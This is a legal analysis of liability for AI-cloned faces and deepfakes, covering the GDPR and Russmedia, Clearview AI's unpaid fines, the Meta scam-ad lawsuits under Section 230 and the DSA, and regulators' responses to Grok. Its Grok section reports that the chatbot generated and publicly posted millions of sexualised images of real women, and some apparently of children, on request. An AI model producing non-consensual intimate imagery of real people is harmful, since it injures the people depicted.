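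A platform could also argue that ordinary activities such as sorting and recommending content should not make it a controller. In *Cyando*, a 2021 copyright case, the Court let YouTube keep its safe harbour although it sorted videos into categories and recommended them according to users' preferences. Russmedia did much the same with its advertisements. The argument became weaker in June 2026, when the Court ruled that a service can lose the safe harbour if it uses an algorithm to control how content spreads (Hof, 2026, *The Algorithm, Singular*). In September 2026, Frankfurt judges relied on Meta's advertising auction and feed ranking to deny it hosting protection over fake advertisements, according to *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026).

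Platforms can also point out that the Digital Services Act (DSA) has replaced the hosting rules the Court interpreted. The old directive did "not apply" to data protection questions, while the DSA is "without prejudice" to the GDPR. Some lawyers think the new wording gives the DSA and the GDPR equal rank. Linklaters expects courts to treat the DSA the same way as the directive, and the Hamburg authority agrees.

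Freedom of expression gives platforms better grounds for a narrow reading. The Court weighed privacy and data protection but did not discuss the rights of the people who post. That omission matters more for a social network, where people argue about politics and write about their friends, than for classified advertisements. Keller cites a post wishing someone a happy Diwali, which may reveal their religion, and a photograph of a private person using a wheelchair, which may reveal a disability. If a network had to get proof of consent before publishing either, it would delay or block much harmless speech. In a companion article, *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026), Keller warns that platforms will have an incentive to remove far more lawful expression.

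### How regulators and courts have used it

The data protection commissioners of Berlin and Hamburg, in *EuGH-Urteil in der Rechtssache Russmedia* (2025), welcomed the ruling on the day it appeared. Hamburg's later guidance tries to apply it to social networks without making them check every post. It treats a network as a controller if the network spreads personal content in its own interest, for example by ranking posts to suit its business. What the network then has to do depends on who posted the content and whether anyone has complained:

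| Situation | What Hamburg expects of the network |
|---|---|
| A private user uploads a post | Normally no identity check or screening in advance |
| A commercial account uploads a post | Reasonable measures against unlawful sensitive content, which may include an identity check |
| Someone reports an unlawful post | Removal, and measures against recognisably identical copies |

The authority calls the duty to look for copies "notice and sweep", which is a form of stay-down duty. It would apply to sensitive data and to other serious violations, such as gross defamation.

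This division makes sense for clones. Before publication, a network cannot tell whether the woman in a video agreed to it, or even whether the video is genuine. Once she has reported an intimate deepfake, software can find exact copies without anyone judging them again. Hamburg's approach would not have kept the video off the network, since the maker used a private account, but she would not have to report every copy. A pornographic site that accepts anonymous uploads has a weaker case for leniency, because its operator knows that users post sexual images and the site resembles Russmedia's marketplace in nearly every way that mattered to the Court.

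Hamburg's guidance does not bind any court, and Ireland's authority normally leads on cross-border complaints against platforms whose main European office is in Ireland. German judges have not settled the question either. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had paused a case against Meta to wait for the *Russmedia* ruling. After a hearing on 27 October 2026, it decided to send its own questions to the Court of Justice, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*.

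The claimant is Renate Künast, a Green politician. When an author got another guest's surname wrong in a 2010 television discussion, Künast told him that integration begins with a German like him remembering the guest's name. People later circulated a meme with Künast's picture and an invented version of the quotation, in which integration begins with Germans learning Turkish. Meta removed the meme when she reported it but refused to block similar ones, as the law firm Loschelder (2026) explains. The lower courts ordered Meta to block them. Künast said at the hearing that a private person could not hire 30 people to search the world for equivalent posts.

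Künast's case is closer to cloning than *Russmedia* in one respect, because someone published words she never said beside her picture. It should also show whether the stay-down duty extends to social networks and to lies that are not sexual. Künast first sued in April 2021, and the answer may take more than a year.

### What the GDPR gives a cloned person

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is true. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, so it must cover inaccurate data. A video with the face of the woman in Madrid relates to her even if the body belongs to someone else and the scene never happened. *Russmedia* supports this reading for intimate deepfakes, because the Court treated the advertisement as containing sensitive data even though the woman in the advertisement said it was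 untrue.

A harmless-looking clone, such as an AI narrator with the accountant's voice, is also personal data if people can recognise her. It would not usually be sensitive data, so the publisher could argue that its legitimate interests outweigh hers, but it would struggle to explain why it needed her voice in particular.

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so it may not cover a man who makes an intimate deepfake and keeps it on his own phone. He loses the exemption if he posts it publicly, because the Court of Justice held in 2003, in a case about a Swedish church volunteer's web page, that the exemption does not cover publication to an indefinite number of people. Sharing the deepfake in a small private chat is harder to classify. The exemption does not protect the company whose app he used, because the GDPR's preamble states that the law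 still applies to those who provide the means for household processing.

Under Article 17, the woman can require a controller to erase data it has processed unlawfully. The controller normally has a month to respond, so a platform's own reporting form may well be faster. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that she wants links and copies erased. She has no right to erasure where publication is necessary for freedom of expression, which will matter for satire and news. The Hamburg authority points out that the Court did not hold in *Russmedia* that Article 17 lets a person demand that content stay down. She may need to rely on national law for that, as Künast did.

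Article 82 entitles her to compensation for financial loss and for distress. Her distress does not have to be serious, but she must prove that she suffered harm and that the breach caused it. Where several controllers are responsible for the same harm, each is liable for all of it. If a court treats the host as a joint controller with the maker, she can claim the whole sum from the host and leave it to pursue the maker. The host is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

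Awards are often small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a mere loss of control over the data. An intimate deepfake should bring a far larger award, and the €7,000 that the Romanian woman first won is a better guide, although she lost it on appeal.

Article 79 of the GDPR lets a claimant sue a controller in the country where she habitually lives. She does not have to show that her centre of interests is there or split her damages claim by country. Unlike the special rule for torts in the Brussels I bis Regulation, Article 79 also covers defendants based outside the EU. The GDPR supplies the main rules on liability, which avoids much of the uncertainty over which country's personality right applies. All of this applies only if the GDPR binds the defendant.

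### When the GDPR binds a company outside the EU

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers the processing of personal data connected with the activities of an office or other establishment in the EU. A large US platform with an Irish subsidiary that serves Europeans can hardly dispute that the GDPR applies to it. Ireland's data protection authority is investigating Grok, an AI chatbot, on this basis, and the UK authority has opened its own inquiry under similar British rules.

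A company with no EU establishment has to comply with the GDPR only if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. A website does not count as an offer to people in the EU merely because they can open it. Prices in euros, text in Spanish or advertisements aimed at Spain would be evidence of an offer.

Suppose the app company is in Manila and sells subscriptions in Spain, but the woman in Madrid has never been its customer. Article 3 refers to processing the data of people in the Union in connection with offers to "such data subjects", so the company could argue that it never offered her anything. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, because otherwise a photo app would owe duties only to its users. The Court of Justice does not seem to have decided the point for cloning tools.

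If the app sells only in the Philippines, her position is much worse. Producing one fake video is not obviously monitoring, so neither condition applies. The GDPR probably does not bind the maker in Manila either, because he offers no service and monitors nobody, even though the harm happens in Madrid. Her GDPR claim is therefore most useful against the host.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

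Regulators have tested the GDPR's reach most fully against Clearview AI, a US company that collects photographs of faces from the public internet and lets its clients, mainly police forces, search them. Clearview does not generate images, but like many operators of cloning tools, it has no European office and uses pictures of people who have never dealt with it.

A company with a main office in the EU usually answers to one lead regulator. Clearview has no such office, so each national authority could act separately:

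| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview come to more than €95 million, but there appears to be no public record that any of these authorities has collected any of it. The orders to delete Europeans' photographs have also had little effect. France added its second penalty because Clearview had sent no proof that it was complying. Clearview has maintained that it has no customers or place of business in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it.

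A British tribunal at first sided with Clearview, cancelling its UK fine in October 2023 because the company served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this put Clearview's activities outside the scope of the legislation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, appealed.

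In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO on 6 October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape data protection law merely because its clients are foreign governments. It also interpreted "monitoring" broadly, so that the term can include automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if nobody is actively watching the people concerned. A company can also fall under the law because its processing relates to monitoring by its clients.

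The ruling settled only whether the ICO had the power to act. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains that the lower tribunal still had to consider Clearview's other objections to the fine. In December 2025, more than three years after the fine, Clearview got permission to challenge the jurisdiction ruling in the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

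The broad reading of "monitoring" could help against a company that builds a searchable library of people's faces or voices, but it does much less against an app that turns one uploaded photograph into one fake. For most cloning tools, a regulator would have to show that the company offered its service to people in Europe, and would then have the same difficulty collecting a fine. Italy's order against ClothOff's company in the British Virgin Islands raises that difficulty too.

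European authorities have looked for ways to apply pressure without relying on American courts. The Dutch regulator said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could then be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

Clearview made its largest known concession in the United States, where a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave Americans in its database a 23 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. Many of their claims relied on an Illinois biometric privacy statute. European regulators applied a broader law and imposed much larger fines, but they had no access to the company's assets.

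Compensation awarded to an individual under Article 82 of the GDPR might be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine, because it is not a public penalty. An American app company could still invoke the SPEECH Act to resist enforcement, so the woman in Madrid would do better to collect from a hosting company with assets in Ireland.

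## Lawsuits against Meta over scam advertisements with cloned faces

Lawsuits over scam advertisements show that even a platform with ample assets can be hard to hold liable. Typically, fraudsters abroad use a clone of a well-known person to recommend a fake investment and pay a platform to show the advertisement. Viewers lose their savings, and the person cloned appears to have endorsed a fraud. The advertiser is usually untraceable, but the platform earned money from the advertisement.

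Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, has been fighting such advertisements since 2019. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss* sets out his allegations. Facebook advertisements used his name and face to sell cryptocurrency and other bogus investments. Some were deepfake videos, and others carried testimonials from people who had supposedly turned $250 into millions within months. An investigation Forrest paid for found that the advertisers were outside the United States, including in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia.

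He had better access to Meta than almost any other victim. A senior executive in Australia gave him a "direct line" for reporting the advertisements, and Meta's lawyers later wrote that the company had adjusted its detection systems. The advertisements continued, and in November 2019 he wrote an open letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Two years later he sued the company in California.

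### Whom Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Under it, a court may not treat a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A company that relies on it has to show three things:

- It acted as a provider of such a service, a term that courts read broadly enough to include social networks.
- Somebody else provided the content.
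- The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that content.

A company does not have to remove anything to use the Section 230 defence, so a host that ignores a complaint can still rely on it. Being paid for an advertisement does not in itself rule out the defence either. Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that the statute has protected companies from liability for other people's scam advertisements for many years.

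Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and American courts disagree about whether that exception includes a state right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that it covers only federal intellectual property. The court reasoned that including state rights would fatally undermine the protection Congress had given online services. Volokh points out in *Mike Huckabee's False-Advertising-Related Case Against Meta Can Go Forward* that the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, applies the exception to state publicity claims.

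This gives claimants a reason to sue Meta in Delaware, its state of incorporation. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued there in July 2024 after Facebook advertisements used his name and photograph to sell CBD, a cannabis extract. According to Goldman's *Courts Are Echoing The Third Circuit’s Repeal of Section 230*, the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence but still dismissed the case because Huckabee had not made out the elements of his claims.

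The judge later allowed the case to go forward, finding it plausible that Meta knew of facts that made the misuse apparent. One of the advertisements led to a fake Fox News article, the pairing of Huckabee and CBD was odd, and fraudulent CBD advertisements had appeared on Facebook before. Huckabee still had to allege something about what Meta knew, even in the more favourable court.

The woman in Madrid could also sue Meta in Delaware, but she would need a publicity right that applies to her. Huckabee relied on an Arkansas statute. No American court seems to have decided whether the intellectual property exception covers a foreign image right based on dignity.

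### Forrest v. Meta

Forrest sued in September 2021 in a California state court, and Meta moved the case to federal court. The case was on hold until November 2023 while he pursued Meta in Australia, where an individual can prosecute a foreign company if public prosecutors consent. They declined in April 2024, as Stempel reported for Reuters, so only the American lawsuit remained.

Meta asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss Forrest's lawsuit. Forrest argued that Section 230 could not apply because all the relevant conduct took place outside the United States. Pitts rejected that argument in June 2024. He reasoned that Section 230 limits liability in American courts, so it applies to cases there regardless of where the events occurred. A foreign claimant who sues Meta in the United States therefore faces a Section 230 defence even if the advertisement deceived only people in his own country.

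Forrest also argued that Meta had helped make the advertisements. A company loses Section 230 protection for content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. According to Forrest, the scammers supplied basic material and Meta's software determined the finished product. One tool, switched on by default, combined the advertiser's images, video, text and audio in different ways and adjusted them for each viewer. Another used generative AI to improve the visuals and add music and 3-D animation.

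Pitts observed that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools contributed to these particular advertisements. But a court can dismiss a case under Section 230 at that stage only if the complaint leaves no factual dispute about the defence, and Pitts found that Forrest's complaint left one. Forrest said it was the first time a social media company had tried and failed to use Section 230 as a defence in a US civil case over its advertising business.

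The ruling leaves Forrest to prove that Meta's tools contributed to the false endorsement that made the advertisements unlawful, which will be difficult. Adding music or brightening a picture does not obviously contribute to it, but writing a new sentence that recommends the investment in his name does. The outcome may depend on what each finished advertisement looked like and which parts came from Meta.

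Two of Forrest's claims survived, one for misappropriation of his name and likeness and one for negligence. Misappropriation requires that Meta used his identity to its own advantage, and a fee it would have earned from any advertisement might not count. Forrest alleged that his famous face kept users engaged and so increased Meta's profits, which Pitts accepted as sufficient. The accountant in Madrid could hardly make the same argument, because her face is not famous. Meta also argued that the two-year time limit had started in 2014, when Forrest discovered fake Facebook pages in his name. Pitts disagreed because the advertisements were a different use of his identity.

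### The missing advertising records

Since then the parties have argued mainly about evidence. In its *Order re November 24, 2025 Discovery Dispute*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California explains that it confined the first phase of evidence-gathering to the facts behind the Section 230 defence. Forrest needed Meta's records of the advertisements in their final form, but much of that data no longer existed.

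In April 2026 he asked Pitts to penalize Meta for losing the data by barring it from using Section 230, according to Billionaires.Africa (2026). On 10 August Pitts found that Meta had destroyed the data or allowed its deletion. Pitts called Meta's claim that it had needed two years to discover that the data existed in its own systems "simply not credible". He found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm, as AFP reported in The Standard.

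The judge left the Section 230 defence in place. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) describes what he ordered instead:

- Meta may not argue that Forrest could have proved wrongdoing only with Meta's own data.
- The jury will have to assume, wherever records are missing, that the scammers used Meta's tools to create the advertisement.
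- Meta must pay Forrest's fees and costs.

The jury instruction fills a large gap in his evidence by establishing that the tools were involved, though he may still have to show that they contributed to the false endorsement. He could ask for these penalties because his lawyers had put Meta on notice in 2019, which created a duty to keep the evidence. Anyone who finds a cloned advertisement should send a similar letter early, even if a lawsuit seems unlikely.

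A hearing on immunity was expected by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's report. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, more than five years after Forrest sued. If Meta loses on immunity, it probably cannot appeal until the lawsuit ends. On the same day as the ruling on the missing data, the Ninth Circuit held in another case against Meta that it had no power to hear an appeal over Section 230 before the lawsuit ended, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

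### When Meta's AI writes the advertisement

Another judge of the same court, Richard Seeborg, decided two similar cases on 24 March 2026, with opposite results. Both involved Chinese penny stocks that fraudsters promoted on Facebook and Instagram, then sold at inflated prices.

Investors who had lost money brought *Bouck v. Meta*. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes one advertisement that appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoting a stock-tip group. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea into new text, images and video. Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation because, although the scammers had supplied the inspiration, the resulting language was "still the creation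 of Meta".

In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) raises the broader possibility that Section 230 has little application to anything new that a generative model produces. The investors lost anyway. Seeborg ruled in June that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the investors' case was in substance a securities case, and a 1998 federal statute barred them from bringing it under state law. Another judge dismissed two more investor lawsuits for the same reason in July. The statute should not stop someone like O'Leary from suing over his likeness, because his claim would not depend on having bought the shares.

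In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the claimants were the people who had been impersonated. Scammers ran advertisements with the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, and words they had invented for him, to draw users into WhatsApp groups. There, someone posing as Suddeth urged users to buy shares in Pheton Holdings, which later lost about 90 per cent of its value within minutes. Suddeth's lawyers alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped to create them.

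*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, treats Meta's targeting systems as neutral tools that the scammers chose to misuse. Suddeth's publicity claims failed because, under Ninth Circuit precedent, Section 230's intellectual property exception does not cover rights under state law. Section 230 did not bar his contract claim, but that claim failed because Meta's terms forbid advertisers to run scams and do not promise that Meta will stop them.

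Suddeth and another adviser tried again with a narrower complaint. They dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in encrypted WhatsApp chats. Meta called this "fatal" to their case, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). At a hearing that August, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", Law360 reported in *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. No final ruling seems to have followed by early December.

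Forrest and Suddeth made much the same complaint, but Forrest alleged that Meta had helped to make the advertisements. Few people in their position could know whether that was true, because they see only the finished advertisement and Meta has the records of who or what produced each part. A legal test that depends on those records favours claimants who can afford to argue over evidence for years.

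### The European safe harbour

Under the safe harbour in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host is not liable for illegal content that a user has stored if it does not actually know about the content. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access to it. For damages claims, it also loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

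Hosts usually gain that knowledge through a complaint. Under Article 16 of the DSA, a notice has this effect if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A doctor's notice should meet that standard if it identifies a post advertising a product with his likeness and states that he has never endorsed it, but a notice about a disputed piece of satire may not.

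Article 6 also leaves courts free to order a host to end or prevent an infringement, even if the host owes no damages. The Munich appeal court (OLG München) confirmed in *Endurteil v. 20.01.2026* (2026) that the safe harbour does not displace German law on such orders. It applied German law under a national conflict rule that lets an injured person choose the law of the place where the harm occurred. Someone harmed in Germany can therefore rely on German law against a host based elsewhere, although the limits on claims against online services from other EU countries still apply.

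### Hirschhausen and the duty to find copies

In an AI-generated video that spread on social media, the German physician and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen appeared to advertise a weight-loss product. Meta removed the video after he reported it, but deleted an almost identical one only after a second complaint, according to heise online's *Doctor wins in court*. The regional court in Frankfurt rejected his request to prohibit Meta from distributing any video with the same content.

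The Frankfurt appeal court ruled for him on 4 March 2025 in urgent proceedings. Once a host has been notified of an unlawful post, it has a "stay-down" duty to also block posts with equivalent content, even if the victim sends no further notice (MTR Legal, *Host provider must block deepfake video*).

The court gave examples of changes that do not make a post different enough to escape the duty:

- a new resolution, size or crop
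- a colour filter
- altered typographical characters
- an added caption that leaves the message unchanged

Scammers can make any of these changes in seconds to get past software that searches for exact copies. If each altered version required a new complaint, Hirschhausen would have had to keep watching Facebook indefinitely. But judging by the examples, the duty may not cover a new clone of him selling a different pill with a different script. Although that would be another false endorsement, it does not obviously have the same content.

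Meta could not appeal further. Hirschhausen's lawyer said in a law firm statement quoted by heise online that victims could now charge a host for warning letters about copies it should have found, sue directly, and possibly obtain compensation. Hirschhausen won an order against Meta in the urgent proceedings but no damages.

The decision built on the same court's ruling for the politician Renate Künast, which also required Meta to keep a quotation falsely attributed to her off Facebook. According to HateAid (2024), which supported her lawsuit, the judges reasoned that only the platform could find unlawful posts effectively and remove them promptly. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the EU's Court of Justice had already allowed orders against equivalent posts, provided the host does not have to assess each one independently. Hirschhausen's examples fit that limit well because none changes what he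 appears to endorse.

### Two routes when nobody can find the advertiser

| | Forrest in California | Hirschhausen in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| **What he has to show about Meta** | It helped to create what made the advertisements unlawful | It knew of one unlawful video and failed to block an equivalent one |
| **Main evidence** | Meta's internal records | His complaint and the two videos |
| **Position in early December 2026** | No ruling on immunity | Order against Meta, with no further appeal |
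| **Compensation** | Possible if he wins at trial, including punitive damages | None in the urgent proceedings |

Neither man had to find the advertiser, but the Frankfurt route is better for someone who mainly wants the advertisements to stop. Hirschhausen did not have to prove how Meta's software works. The woman in Madrid would be in a similar position if fraudsters used her face, because the DSA applies in Spain and a Spanish court could make the same kind of order. The German decision does not bind Spanish judges, so she would have to persuade them to follow it. Karabegovic concludes that EU law protects people against deepfakes on social media more broadly than US law does.

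The comparison between Europe and the United States is closer for claimants who want damages. A European claimant has to overcome the Article 6 safe harbour, for example by proving that Meta knew about an advertisement and left it up, and then prove her loss. A data protection claim based on *Russmedia* might avoid the safe harbour. Forrest is seeking compensation and punitive damages in the United States, and he would not need a foreign court to enforce an American judgment against Meta. But few people can spend five years litigating a preliminary defence.

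Forrest probably could not have used the European route for advertisements aimed at Australians. If he won damages in Australia and tried to collect them in the United States, Meta might be able to raise Section 230 under the SPEECH Act, so he would do better to collect from any assets Meta has in Australia.

### The platforms' reply

Platforms object that they cannot check everything their users publish. In September 2026, Meta asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over scam advertisements, arguing that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). In Europe, Article 8 of the DSA also forbids authorities from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store.

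The ban on general monitoring does not rule out a search for copies of one known video, because software can compare new uploads with the original. A broader definition of "equivalent" that covered every false endorsement by Hirschhausen would require Meta to examine all videos of him, including real interviews and news reports about the scam, and decide which were genuine. Such a duty would be hard to distinguish from general monitoring, at least for a person who often appears on television.

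Platforms can also be sued for removing advertisements. Goldman describes a lawsuit against Google by an advertiser whose advertisements it had suspended. He argues that if courts hold platforms liable both for showing scams and for wrongly removing honest advertisements, platforms have to get every decision "just right". This is a good argument against liability for every missed scam, but a much weaker one against a duty that begins only after the person shown has reported the advertisement, because the platform then has a specific reason to act.

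The impossibility argument is also weaker for advertisements than for ordinary posts. Advertisers have to give Meta payment and contact details, and Meta has its own process for reviewing their advertisements. In *Bouck*, Seeborg thought that "even a cursory look" would have raised suspicion about the advertisement. Meta answered that software had done the review, and he replied that choosing to use software did not entitle the company to plead ignorance. Goldman criticises him for deciding so quickly when a machine "knows" something, which is a hard question. The criticism is fair, but it is reasonable to expect a company that sells an advertisement to check it more carefully than an ordinary post.

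Under the reasoning of the September 2026 Frankfurt ruling, which denied Meta hosting protection, the victim of a fake advertisement might not need to notify Meta first. The duty to look for equivalent posts is less secure because the EU's Court of Justice could reject it in Künast's case. Someone like Hirschhausen may then have to report each altered copy again.

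## The international response to Grok's sexualised images

In most of the cases so far, one company made the clone and another showed it to the public. On the social network X, Elon Musk's businesses did both. A user could reply to a woman's photograph by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress her, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. The defendant was easy to identify, and authorities in Asia, Europe and North America began to act within three weeks.

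### How many images Grok made

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok posted over 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times its total for the previous nine days.

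The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| **All Grok images** | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| **Images examined** | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| **Method** | Two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | AI-assisted classification, scaled up to the total |
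| **What it counted** | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children |
| **Estimate** | At least 1.8 million (41%) | About 3 million (65%) |

The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of these, 101 appeared to show children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on so few images, sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

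The definition of "sexualised" affects the counts more than sampling error does. The CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear, and neither count measured whether the person shown had agreed, so three million is not an estimate of illegal images. Even a small fraction of three million would still be large compared with the 43,000 videos held at its 2023 peak by MrDeepFakes, the site where Anthony Rotondo posted his images.

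### How X and xAI restricted the tool

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also geo-blocked the generation of such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", but did not list the jurisdictions.

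A geo-block of this kind depends on where the user is, not on where the person in the photograph lives. It will not stop a user in a country that allows such images from using a photograph of the woman in Madrid, however strict Spanish law is.

The January restrictions also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On X itself, Conger and her colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June 2026, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

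### How quickly each authority acted

The last column shows the time from the feature's launch on 29 December 2025. Some authorities may have taken further steps since those listed.

| Authority | Legal basis | Main steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Power to block online services | Blocked Grok on 10 January, restored it on 1 February | 12 days to the block |
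| Malaysia's communications regulator | Power to block online services | Blocked Grok on 11 January, restored it on 23 January | 13 days to the block |
| California's Attorney General | State laws on deepfake pornography and unfair competition | Opened an investigation on 14 January, sent a formal demand on 16 January | 18 days to the demand |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened an investigation on 12 January, narrowed it on 14 October | No decision after 11 months |
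| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision after 11 months |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February | 36 days to the search |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | UK data protection law | Opened an investigation on 3 February | 36 days to the opening |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR | Opened an inquiry on 17 February | 50 days to the opening |

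Indonesia and Malaysia were the fastest to block Grok because they did not have to prove a breach through a long procedure first. The Philippines soon blocked it too. All three countries restored access after xAI promised extra safeguards, so the blocks put pressure on the company. However, they did not remove images that Grok had already posted, and a block in Malaysia does not stop a user in London from using Grok to digitally undress a Malaysian woman.

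California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing intimate deepfakes. The letter was not a court order, so he would have to sue to enforce it, as San Francisco sued the nudification sites. He would have the advantage that xAI has offices in the state.

### Ofcom's case and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. The Act requires a social network to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X's Irish company met those duties for intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

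Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment providers and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site in the UK. Before taking any of these steps, Ofcom has to issue a provisional notice setting out its evidence and let X respond. It had not announced such a notice by early December.

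In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with accounts Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By October, Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. That will probably speed up a decision, and it keeps the part of the case that matters to people sexualised in Grok's images.

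On 3 February Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate xAI. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's images on X, but had much less power over a user who made one privately in the Grok app. The Act was written for hosts, so it is poorly suited to harm that begins with the company operating the tool.

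### The EU duty to assess systemic risk

The DSA also places extra duties on very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must look for the risks their services pose to society and reduce them. In outline, a platform has to:

1. Identify its systemic risks at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, children or victims of gender-based violence.
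2. Carry out another assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
3. Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.
4. Have independent auditors check its compliance, and publish the results.

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*, that fine was for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and restricting researchers' access to data.

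Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk assessment reports and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its dissemination a low risk. After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. X might argue that Grok was a separate product outside the scope of the reports.

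This duty gives the Commission a simpler case than a victim would have. The Commission can compare X's reports with what X knew or should have expected, without establishing who appears in each image, whether she consented or which country's law protects her likeness. It is harder to determine how much harm a proper assessment would have prevented and what safeguards would have been reasonable.

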